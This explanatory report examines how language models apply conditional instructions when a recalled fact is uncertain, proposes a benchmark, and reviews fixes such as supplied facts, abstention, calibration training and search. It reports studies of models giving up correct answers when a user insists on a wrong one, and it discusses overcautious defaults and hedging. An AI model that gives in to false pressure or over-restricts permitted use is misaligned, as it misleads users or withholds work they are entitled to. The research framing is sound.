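| 0.5 | 50% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 59% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 95% |

The sum is the same as the earlier one for a calibrated model's accuracy, but agreement doesn't depend on calibration. For example, a model that always files Armstrong under A has perfect agreement because it makes the same choice each time, even though that choice is wrong.

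An average over many musicians can also hide differences between them. If two filings of the same musician differ 42% of the time on average, P may be 0.3 for every musician. Or P may be 0.5 for 84% of them, whose filings would differ half the time, and 0 or 1 for the rest (0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42). An editor could check only the musicians whose letter changes in the second case, but would have to check everyone in the first. Telling the cases apart requires many filings of each musician.

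Sampling settings also affect consistency. Developers can make a model always choose the most likely token, usually by setting a value called temperature to zero. The filings would then nearly always agree, but the model would be no surer of the birth year. Repeating a question at temperature zero therefore mostly tests whether the software is stable.

Staff at Full Fact, the UK's fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The resulting report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, is the first from a benchmark launched in 2026. Consistency was one of its five criteria and meant giving materially the same answer over time and when the wording changed. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, which appears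 to cover the same report, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

Many answers were accurate and reliable, and Full Fact reports clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one where a model abandoned a coherent answer. More often, chatbots gave outdated figures as current or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. In the second case, the right answer depends on where the user lives, and the chatbot picked a rule without asking.

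Repeating a check daily finds errors that a single check would miss. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer on one day in ten, a single check has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Seventy daily checks would catch it about seven times on average, and the chance of missing it on all seventy days is less than 0.1%.

But the design can't show why an answer changed. The chatbot may have sampled a different answer, its developer may have updated the model, or a search may have returned different pages. For some questions, the right answer may have changed. New pages online don't always correct a chatbot's answer. In a separate trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims spreading online, and several gave misinformation both before and after the charity published articles about them. To isolate the effect of sampling, researchers would have to repeat the question many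 times within a short period, with the same model version and search switched off.

### When a user insists on the wrong answer

An answer can also change within a conversation. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied what happens when a user wrongly corrects a model's correct answer. They started with 1,500 factual questions and kept, for each model, those it answered correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user then argued for a plausible wrong answer in up to four messages. The user first contradicted the model, then confidently asserted the wrong answer, then insisted on it, and finally appealed to an authority. As soon as the model adopted the wrong answer, they saved the conversation and asked the question again, both in that conversation and in a new one.

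The main study covered eight small models that ran on local computers, with written reasoning switched off:

| Model | Questions it knew | Adopted the wrong answer | Of those, right when asked again in the same conversation | Of those, right in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 97 | 89.7% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
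| Llama 3.2 1B | 97 | 95.9% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 22 | 90.9% | 45.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 67 | 92.5% | 100.0% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 174 | 51.7% | 83.3% | 91.1% |

The larger Llama model and the 7B DeepSeek model gave in to the user about equally often. But when asked again in the same conversation, the DeepSeek model was always right, while the Llama model was nearly always wrong. If a user had persuaded each model to accept 1900 for Armstrong and then asked for the catalogue entry, the Llama model would probably have chosen A and the DeepSeek model B.

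The last two columns are not fully comparable, because the question in the new conversation also told the model to answer independently. In a stricter comparison, Dutta and colleagues kept the wording of the question the same and changed only the earlier messages. The larger Llama model got 16 of 46 answers right when it saw the whole argument, and 42 of 46 when it saw only the original question and a neutral reply. The differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were too small to rule out chance.

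How often models gave up their answers also depended heavily on the user's wording. Two of the researchers each wrote six other versions of a one-message contradiction. On average, these persuaded the three models tested 13 to 29 percentage points less often than the standard version, so the percentages in the table are specific to one script. They also don't show how large models behave. In a related test, six bigger open models, with up to 120 billion parameters, adopted a wrong answer 87 times. They were then right 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a new one, so starting a new conversation did not help them.

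A model that gives the same answer every time in one setup may still answer differently in another. At temperature zero, the models gave identical outputs in all 276 cases that the researchers ran three times. But when the researchers corrected their setup and reran the larger Llama model's saved conversations, the number of right answers rose from 7 to 16 out of 46.

A model that never gave in would not be ideal either, because users are sometimes right. If a model learned Armstrong's old birth date, for example, a user who corrects it to 1901 is right. Dutta and colleagues tried a rule for handling changed answers: ask the model the question again in two new conversations, and abstain if the answers differ. The rule reduced the cases in which a false answer persisted from 2 to 0 out of 200. But when the user's correction was true, the number of right answers fell from 163 to 0 out of 200,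 because the new conversations left out the user's evidence. A test that used only false corrections would have made this rule look like an improvement.

### A test for conditional instructions with doubtful facts

No published benchmark seems to test conditional instructions that depend on a fact the model must recall and is unsure of, though several come close. *LsrIF* (2026) trains models on conditional instructions and scores only the branch that the condition activates, but it builds the condition from text in the prompt. The instructions that Thavarasa and Sukumar collected as typical of deployed systems also depend on the input, for example "If the order total exceeds the limit, flag it; otherwise approve". *MemFail* (2026) tests systems that store summaries for a model to use later. When a text says that someone does something only under a certain condition, the stored summary may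 include the behavior but omit the condition. This would be a serious problem for an instruction given many messages earlier, but it is a different problem from being unsure whether the condition is true.

The following design is a proposal. It needs a set of people, places and works with two or more documented values for the same fact, and good evidence for one of them. It also needs undisputed cases for comparison. For each item, it would run four steps:

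1. Ask for the fact alone, 100 times, each time in a new conversation. This gives the share of answers for each value.
2. Give the instruction together with the fact, for example "Take Armstrong's year of birth as 1900", and repeat this for each value. Then swap the letters A and B, in case the model prefers one of them. Mistakes at this step can't come from recall.
3. Give the instruction without the fact, 100 times in new conversations, for each of several cutoffs on both sides of the disputed values.
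4. After each choice, ask in the same conversation which value the model used.

Moving the cutoff is the most informative part, because different ways of handling doubt produce different patterns. Take the earlier example of a model that gives 1898 a probability of 0.25, 1900 a probability of 0.35 and 1901 a probability of 0.40. If it follows the instruction without mistakes, this is how often it would choose A:

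| Instruction: A if born before | Right branch | Samples a year and applies it | Always uses the likeliest year | Adds up the probabilities and takes the likelier branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1900 | B | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1901 | B | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 1902 | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that applied the instruction backwards would show the reverse pattern, choosing A most often at the earliest cutoff. A model that ignored the condition would choose A equally often at every cutoff.

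The table also shows why counting wrong branches is not enough. At the 1901 cutoff, a model that adds up its probabilities is wrong every time, while one that always uses the likeliest year is always right. But the first model makes better use of its probabilities, and would do better than the second over many musicians if those probabilities were calibrated. Its mistake about Armstrong comes from the probabilities themselves, which step 1 measures.

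The test would report four counts for each cutoff:

- *Wrong branches* are choices that conflict with the best-supported value. Items without a clearly best value would be left out of this count but could stay in the others.
- *Flips* are pairs of runs with different letters. If the model chooses A in 60 of 100 runs, about 48% of all pairs differ.
- *Mismatches* are runs in which the value stated in step 4 leads to the other letter.
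- *Unflagged guesses* are replies that express no doubt although the values from step 1 fall on both sides of the cutoff, for instance with at least 10% on each. A correct letter can still be an unflagged guess.

To measure mismatches, it is important to ask for the letter and the year in the same conversation. Suppose a model samples a year afresh each time and always applies the instruction correctly. With the probabilities above, a year from one conversation and a letter from another would conflict 48% of the time, and the model would seem to ignore its own knowledge. When asked for the year after the letter, a model may state a year that fits the letter it has already written. Asking for the year first would avoid this but change the task, because models apply instructions better once they have written the fact down. The safest approach is to run both orders and report them separately.

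Researchers can also compare the letters with what steps 1 and 2 predict. If step 1 puts a share P of the years before the cutoff, and the model applies the instruction correctly with probability d in step 2, it should choose A with probability

Pd + (1 − P)(1 − d).

With P = 0.6 and d = 0.95, this is 0.59. If the model instead chooses A in 80% of the runs, it is not simply sampling a year and applying the instruction with its usual accuracy. It might be recalling different years when it has a catalogue to fill in, or it might favour the more likely branch. The other cutoffs would help to distinguish between these explanations.

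With 100 runs per step, differences of up to about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance, while 1,000 runs would reduce this to about 4 points. For 200 items and four cutoffs, step 3 would take 80,000 short replies at 100 runs each and 800,000 at 1,000. A sensible compromise would be to run everything 100 times and repeat only the cutoffs where the letters differ from the prediction.

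Three additions would cover more of the situations that matter in practice. Letting the model reason in writing would show how often it writes the year down before it chooses. Having the user state one of the disputed years, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one, would show whether the model accepts true corrections more readily than false ones. Adding a fallback, such as C for uncertain dates, would let researchers report coverage and selective risk. If a model filed 60 of 100 musicians under A or B and got 6 of those wrong, its coverage would be 60% and its selective risk 10%. Researchers should also check whether the model used C at cutoffs such as 1950, where both disputed years lead to the same choice.

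## Ways to reduce the errors

People who write instructions can prevent many wrong-branch errors by changing a sentence or two. Developers who build software around the model can add a search, or a program that makes the final choice. But only those who train the model can improve how well it recalls facts and judges its own confidence.

### Putting the fact in the prompt

The catalogue's author could write "Louis Armstrong was born on 4 August 1901" above the instruction. The model then only has to compare the year with 1901, and *ImplicitHop* suggests that models use facts in the prompt much more reliably than facts they have to recall. But someone has to find the right date first, and if they look up every musician's birthday, they have little need for a model to file the entries. Supplying facts makes sense for a few known problem cases, or for a fact that matters in many conversations.

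The current date and the name of the president are facts of the second kind. In 2025, Anthropic's *System Prompts* gave Claude Opus 4 the date and the information that Donald Trump had won the November 2024 election and taken office on 20 January 2025. Both events came before the model's stated cutoff, the end of January 2025, but probably too close to it for the training data to cover them well.

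Anthropic does the same for events after the cutoff. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, tells the model that Anthropic suspended access to two other Claude models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The prompt says that Claude knows about this only from the notice and should confirm the events if asked. It adds that things may have changed since, so Claude should look for newer information when it can search. The notice and the instruction to confirm the events should keep the model from rejecting them as unfamiliar, the way Gemini 3 rejected the date. The warning that things may have changed should keep it from relying on the notice after it goes out of date.

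Supplied facts go out of date quickly. The 30 October version of the same prompt listed Claude Fable 5.1 among the latest models, and ten days later Anthropic had to change this to 5.2. A newer page, Anthropic's *System prompts*, says that these updates do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. A shop that builds its assistant through the API has to supply the date itself.

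### Naming the source that counts

An author who can't supply the fact can say where the model should get it. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 does this for over-the-counter medicines when the user says the medicine is for a child. Claude must ask for the child's age and weight if the user gives neither. If it can search, it must find the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it must not give a dose from memory and must refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor.

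This fallback is easier to follow than the one for song lyrics because it depends on whether a search found the label, which is much easier to establish. The lyrics fallback applies when Claude is "unsure" of a song's date, but models differ in how sure they have to be before they answer, and some are confident about things they have made up. The drawback of relying on search is that a parent using Claude without it gets no dose, even when the model remembers the right one.

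For the catalogue, the author could write "Use the date in a birth or baptismal record if there is one. Otherwise, use the musician's own statement." The model can then choose between Armstrong's dates, as long as it can identify the source of each.

### Moving the cutoff

If the exact year is not important, the author can move the cutoff away from disputed values. All the reported dates for Armstrong fall before 1902, so changing "before 1901" to "before 1902" puts him under A whichever date the model recalls. The change also moves every other musician born in 1901 from B to A.

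A cutoff next to a round number is generally a poor choice, because reference works often give "about 1900" for people whose birth year is unknown. A cutoff of 1906 would probably divide fewer of them.

Anthropic's rule on lyrics has a margin of this kind. It allows lyrics first published before 1929, but by 2026 US copyright had expired on songs published before 1931. Claude could therefore date a song up to two years too early and still not reproduce a protected one. Anthropic may not have planned this, since 1929 was the legal boundary in 2024. Many instructions cannot include such a margin. For example, an instruction about adults has to use the legal age, even though it is hard to tell a user of 17 from one of 18.

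### The Armstrong instruction with a fallback

The original instruction was "if the musician was born before 1901, file the entry under A, otherwise under B". A better version would be:

> First write the musician's date of birth. If credible sources give other dates, list those too, and prefer a record made at the time of the birth to later statements. File the entry under A if the musician was born before 1901, and under B if the musician was born in 1901 or later. If you do not know which applies, or the dates fall on both sides of the cutoff and none is clearly better supported, file it under C.

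If the model follows both versions correctly, the result depends on what it can recall:

| What the model recalls | Original instruction | Rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Both of Armstrong's dates and the baptismal record | Probably B | B, with both dates listed |
| Both dates, but not where they came from | A or B, perhaps differently next time | C, with both dates listed |
| Only 1900 | A | A, with 1900 shown |
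| No date and no idea of his generation | A guess | C |
| For another musician, 1897 and 1899 | A | A, with both dates listed |

The fallback doesn't help in the third case, because a model that has learned only the wrong date has no information that conflicts with it. But an editor can now see the year and correct it. The model may also fail to use C when it should, since many of the models Schuster and colleagues tested hardly ever chose "Can't be answered". The author should test the instruction on a few musicians with disputed dates before relying on it.

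A fallback can also take more time than it saves. Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 entries, and the model would have to guess between two sections for 100 of them. Without a fallback, about 50 entries end up in the wrong section, and correcting them takes 50 hours at one hour each. If the model files only those 100 under C and an editor needs 12 minutes to check each one, the work takes 20 hours. But if the model is too cautious and files 400 entries under C, checking them takes 80 hours. Here the fallback saves time only if the model uses it for fewer than 250 entries.

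### Who pays for a cautious default

The catalogue's editor suffers from both kinds of mistake and so has a reason to balance them. In other cases, a cautious default mostly harms people other than those who chose it.

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction*, for example, announced that ChatGPT would "default to the under-18 experience" when the company was not confident about someone's age. According to OpenAI, the system now also considers how long an account has existed and how its use changes over time. The settings for teenagers reduce exposure to content such as graphic violence, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and material that promotes extreme dieting.

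The default protects teenagers whom the system would otherwise take for adults, but adults whom it takes for teenagers lose access to some content until they prove their age, which can mean giving up personal data. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* notes that Persona, the company that checks ages for OpenAI, may ask for an official ID or a selfie video. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI acknowledges that asking adults for ID compromises their privacy, but considers this justified. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also says that predictions can change, so an account on the adult version can later be moved to the teenage one.

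Even a fairly accurate system can wrongly restrict many adults, because most users are adults. In an invented example, 90 of every 100 accounts belong to adults, and the system wrongly restricts 5% of these and correctly restricts 90% of the teenagers' accounts. It then restricts 4.5 adults and 9 teenagers, so a third of the restricted accounts belong to adults. This is why an easy way to correct the default matters as much as its accuracy.

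OpenAI's default may still be right. By the earlier formula, if treating a teenager as an adult is 19 times as bad as the reverse, an account should get the adult version only when it is at least 95% likely to belong to an adult. The default is reasonable if OpenAI has judged the harms correctly, but adults who object to handing over an ID might weigh them differently.

The rule on lyrics divides the harm from errors in a similar way. If Claude wrongly reproduces a protected song, Anthropic risks a lawsuit, but if it wrongly refuses to reproduce an old song that is out of copyright, the user goes without the lyrics. Willison points out that the rule appeared within days of news that two large music publishers were suing Anthropic, and doubts that this was a coincidence.

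### Searching before choosing

A system can look up the fact before the model chooses a branch. Requiring the search is safer than leaving it to the model, at least for small models. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters could choose to search Wikipedia or answer directly. On three sets of questions and claims, it searched only 34–41% of the time, and 15–22% of its answers had no support in the evidence. A required search adds a delay and some expense to every entry, including those the model would have got right without it.

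A search also has to find the right page. The ordinary model scored 86.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and completeness when the results included the passage with the answer, and 54.3 when they did not. Questions for which the search fails are probably harder in other ways too, so missing evidence may not explain the whole difference.

If the pages found by a search disagree, as they do about Armstrong, the system should test the condition on the date from each page. If the dates give different results, it should use the source that the author named or file the entry under C. It should not take a majority vote, because several pages may have copied the same mistake.

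Checking a second source, as Anthropic's dosing rule requires, can reveal an error in the first. The second source should be as independent of the first as possible, because the check can't reveal a mistake that both share.

### A model that cannot recall Armstrong

A model may rely on its memory even when given the right page. Cohen and colleagues tried to prevent this by training models that store almost no facts about particular people or places. Before training, they replaced most names in the text with placeholders such as "PERSON184", using the same placeholder for a name throughout a document, but kept dates and numbers. When the model is used, a program replaces the names in the question and the retrieved pages in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

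They trained pairs of small models, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, on the same text with and without names. These are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter pair trained on 20 billion tokens:

| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory (LAMA) | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| Facts from a supplied text (LAMA) | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| Questions about a supplied text (SQuAD) | 49.8% | 56.7% |
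| Expected calibration error with a supplied text | 0.104 | 0.076 |

The model trained without names could recall almost nothing, but it was better at using a text and its confidence was better calibrated. A similar pair, trained on 10 billion tokens, used Wikipedia pages returned by a search to answer questions. The model trained without names scored 63.4 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, while the ordinary model scored 52.8. It also abstained more often (17% compared with 10%). When the search missed the right passage, it scored 62.7, about eight points more than the ordinary model.

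For the catalogue, such a model couldn't use a memory of 1900 to override a page that gives 1901. But it might have trouble connecting the page to the instruction, because the program usually assigns different placeholders to different forms of a name. "Louis Armstrong" in the request and "Armstrong" on the page could look like two people. The program also hides the names of organizations, so the model couldn't recognize a trustworthy museum or newspaper by name. It would have to judge sources by the evidence they cite, such as a baptismal record. Cohen and colleagues did not test pages that contradict each other, and nobody seems to have trained a large model this way.

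### Letting a program choose

Instead of asking for only a letter, the system can ask the model for a short record that gives the date of birth, any other dates it knows, the probability that the musician was born before 1901, and then the letter. Writing before answering helps the model recall facts as well as apply the instruction. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that three open models recalled 6.9 percentage points fewer answers on average when they could not reason first. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt of models that already reasoned helped by only 0.8 points. The longer replies cost slightly more and take longer.

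Once the date is in a separate field, an ordinary program can compare it with 1901 and choose the letter. This eliminates mistakes in applying the instruction, but not mistakes in the date. The program can also apply a threshold to the probability and send doubtful entries to C. *RiskEval* showed that models do this poorly themselves.

The threshold works well only if the probability means what it says. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this with the open model Qwen3-14B. After the model answered a question, they asked it whether the answer was correct, and calculated z, the difference between its scores for "True" and "False". They then converted z into a probability with

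p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β)).

The researchers used 500 questions with known answers to find the values of α and β that made the corrected probabilities match accuracy. With α = 1 and β = 0, the formula gives the model's own uncorrected probability. A program then released only answers with a probability above a threshold of 65% or 85%. Averaged over the two thresholds, the program released answers to 71.0% of TriviaQA questions when it used the uncorrected probabilities, and 35.7% of those answers were wrong. When it used the corrected probabilities, it released answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong.

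An editor could do the same with a few hundred musicians whose birth dates are certain. The editor should ask the model whether each musician was born before 1901, because the program needs the probability that this is true.

### Training for better recall

Reinforcement learning can make a model recall more of what it has already stored. The model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Ma and Hewitt trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B this way on trivia questions, with written reasoning, and rewarded it only for right answers and for using the required format. Its recall rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Accuracy rose modestly, from 71.5% to 74.5%, on StrategyQA, which is the closest of these tests to a conditional instruction because the model has to use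 remembered facts to answer yes or no.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) got larger gains with written reasoning switched off. They trained the models by rewarding right answers, and removed every test question that asked for a fact covered in the training questions. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4%, and Qwen2.5 72B, the largest model they tried, improved from 34.6% to 49.6%.

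The researchers also looked at which mistakes the training fixed, by asking three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each question 128 times before training. Among the questions where a model's most likely answer was wrong before training, training fixed about 52% of those where the right answer had appeared 9–16 times, but only 6–13% of those where it had never appeared. With 256 attempts, the untrained models could usually produce the facts that the trained ones gave immediately. So the training mostly turned right answers that the models rarely gave into their most likely answers.

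It barely improved accuracy on facts that the models rarely got right. On SimpleQA's difficult questions, accuracy stayed between 3% and 6%. An obscure trumpeter's birthday is probably that kind of fact.

This training could also make models guess more often without saying they are unsure, because it rewards only right answers and gives no credit for saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues criticize benchmarks for the same reason. Neither study measured how often its trained models abstained.

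### Training for honest confidence

A developer can also reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence q, and score it by

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

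p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²,

which is highest when q = p. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average if it states 70%, but only 0.40 if it always claims to be certain. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues found that this improved calibration without reducing accuracy. For a conditional instruction, the developer should apply the reward to confidence in the branch rather than in the year.

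Developers can also train a model to decide when to abstain. Terven and colleagues compared this with training a separate selector to decide which of an unchanged model's answers to show. Both approaches used a threshold t. A right answer scored 1 − t points, a wrong answer lost t points, and abstaining scored zero, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's probability of being right was above t.

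They trained the answering model with four variants of reinforcement learning, three times each. For the selector, they trained a second copy of the model on 8,000 answers that they had marked right or wrong, and corrected its probabilities with the formula above. All of these results are averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%:

| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Of those, wrong | Points per question, TriviaQA | Points per question, Natural Questions |
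|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best variant of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Program with corrected probabilities | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Separate selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than the simple program, and fewer of them were wrong. It was better in all three training runs.

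The comparison of the reinforcement learning variants was inconclusive. Each change to the method helped on average, but not in every run, and the uncertainty was large enough to include no effect. The models may have learned so little from the threshold because training depends on how a response scores compared with the model's other responses to the same question. A right answer always scores one point more than a wrong one, whether the threshold is 65% or 85%. So if the model never abstains in a group of responses, the threshold has no effect on what it learns from them. The researchers do not know whether this caused the weak results, and the training runs were small.

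On Natural Questions, every method did worse than always abstaining. At the 85% threshold, the selector should have released only answers at least 85% likely to be right, but 34% of them were wrong. Its probabilities were based on TriviaQA and did not carry over to a different kind of question. Strict grading rejected some correct answers that were worded differently, which made the results look somewhat worse than they were. Correcting the grades for a sample of responses brought the selector's score close to zero, but not clearly above it. An editor who calibrates a selector on jazz musicians should therefore check it again before using it for composers.

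The selector was also faster to train. Its three runs took 1.9 hours on a single machine, compared with 23.7 hours for the 12 runs of reinforcement learning. But it has to score every answer after the model writes it, which adds a step each time someone uses the system.

Training can also target one kind of condition, as Ding and colleagues did when they taught models to check facts against an assumed date.

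### What developers ask of an unsure model

Both OpenAI and Anthropic say publicly that their models should admit doubt. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of errors. In the February 2025 version, "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, ranked below "Do not lie", as the blogger thezvi notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A guideline is a default that the context can override, so a model could reasonably take a request to answer with a single letter as permission to leave out its doubts.

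In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty and not to convey more or less confidence than it has. In the standing prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, the company gives more specific instructions. Claude should say so when it states a figure, name or fact that it can't verify, and say that it doesn't know if it has no real basis for an answer. The prompt also lets Claude decline to give a one-word answer on complex or contested issues, but it doesn't specify whether this covers a simple fact that is in doubt, such as Armstrong's birth year.

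Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 prompts for each rule, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the responses complied. When each company's own model was the judge, Anthropic's models followed their company's rules 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

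These figures are only a rough guide to how models behave today. The newest models in the study were from early 2025, and it used a 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution. The researchers also chose prompts to produce a mix of good and bad responses, so failures were probably more common than in ordinary use. The judges were sometimes too literal, marking down responses that explained how to perform CPR because one rule asked for only generic advice in an emergency. The published averages combine all of a company's rules, so they do not measure how often models admit doubt when they should.

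### Whether more hedging makes models less useful

Some of these methods risk producing assistants that qualify everything and decide nothing. Cohen and colleagues also trained models to say "I don't know the answer" to questions like those they had got wrong. Of the answers these models gave, 53% were right, compared with 42% for ordinary models that withheld their least confident answers. But the trained models answered 20% of all questions correctly, down from 25% for the ordinary models.

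The results of Terven and colleagues show the same trade-off. Out of 100 TriviaQA questions, the untrained model got about 45 right and 34 wrong. With the selector, users would see about 26 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so they would lose 19 right answers and avoid 30 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good, which is surely true for a medicine dose but may not be for a pub quiz.

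However, better judgment can reduce the trade-off. The selector gave users more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the simple program did. Conditional instructions also need less hedging than open questions, because the correct letter is often clear even when the exact year is uncertain.

In its prompts, Anthropic asks Claude to keep caveats brief and spend most of the response on the main answer. In the catalogue, a second date in its own field takes a few words and doesn't interfere with the letter. The model should add such a note only when the doubt could change the letter, because if every entry carries a warning, the editor can't tell which ones to check.
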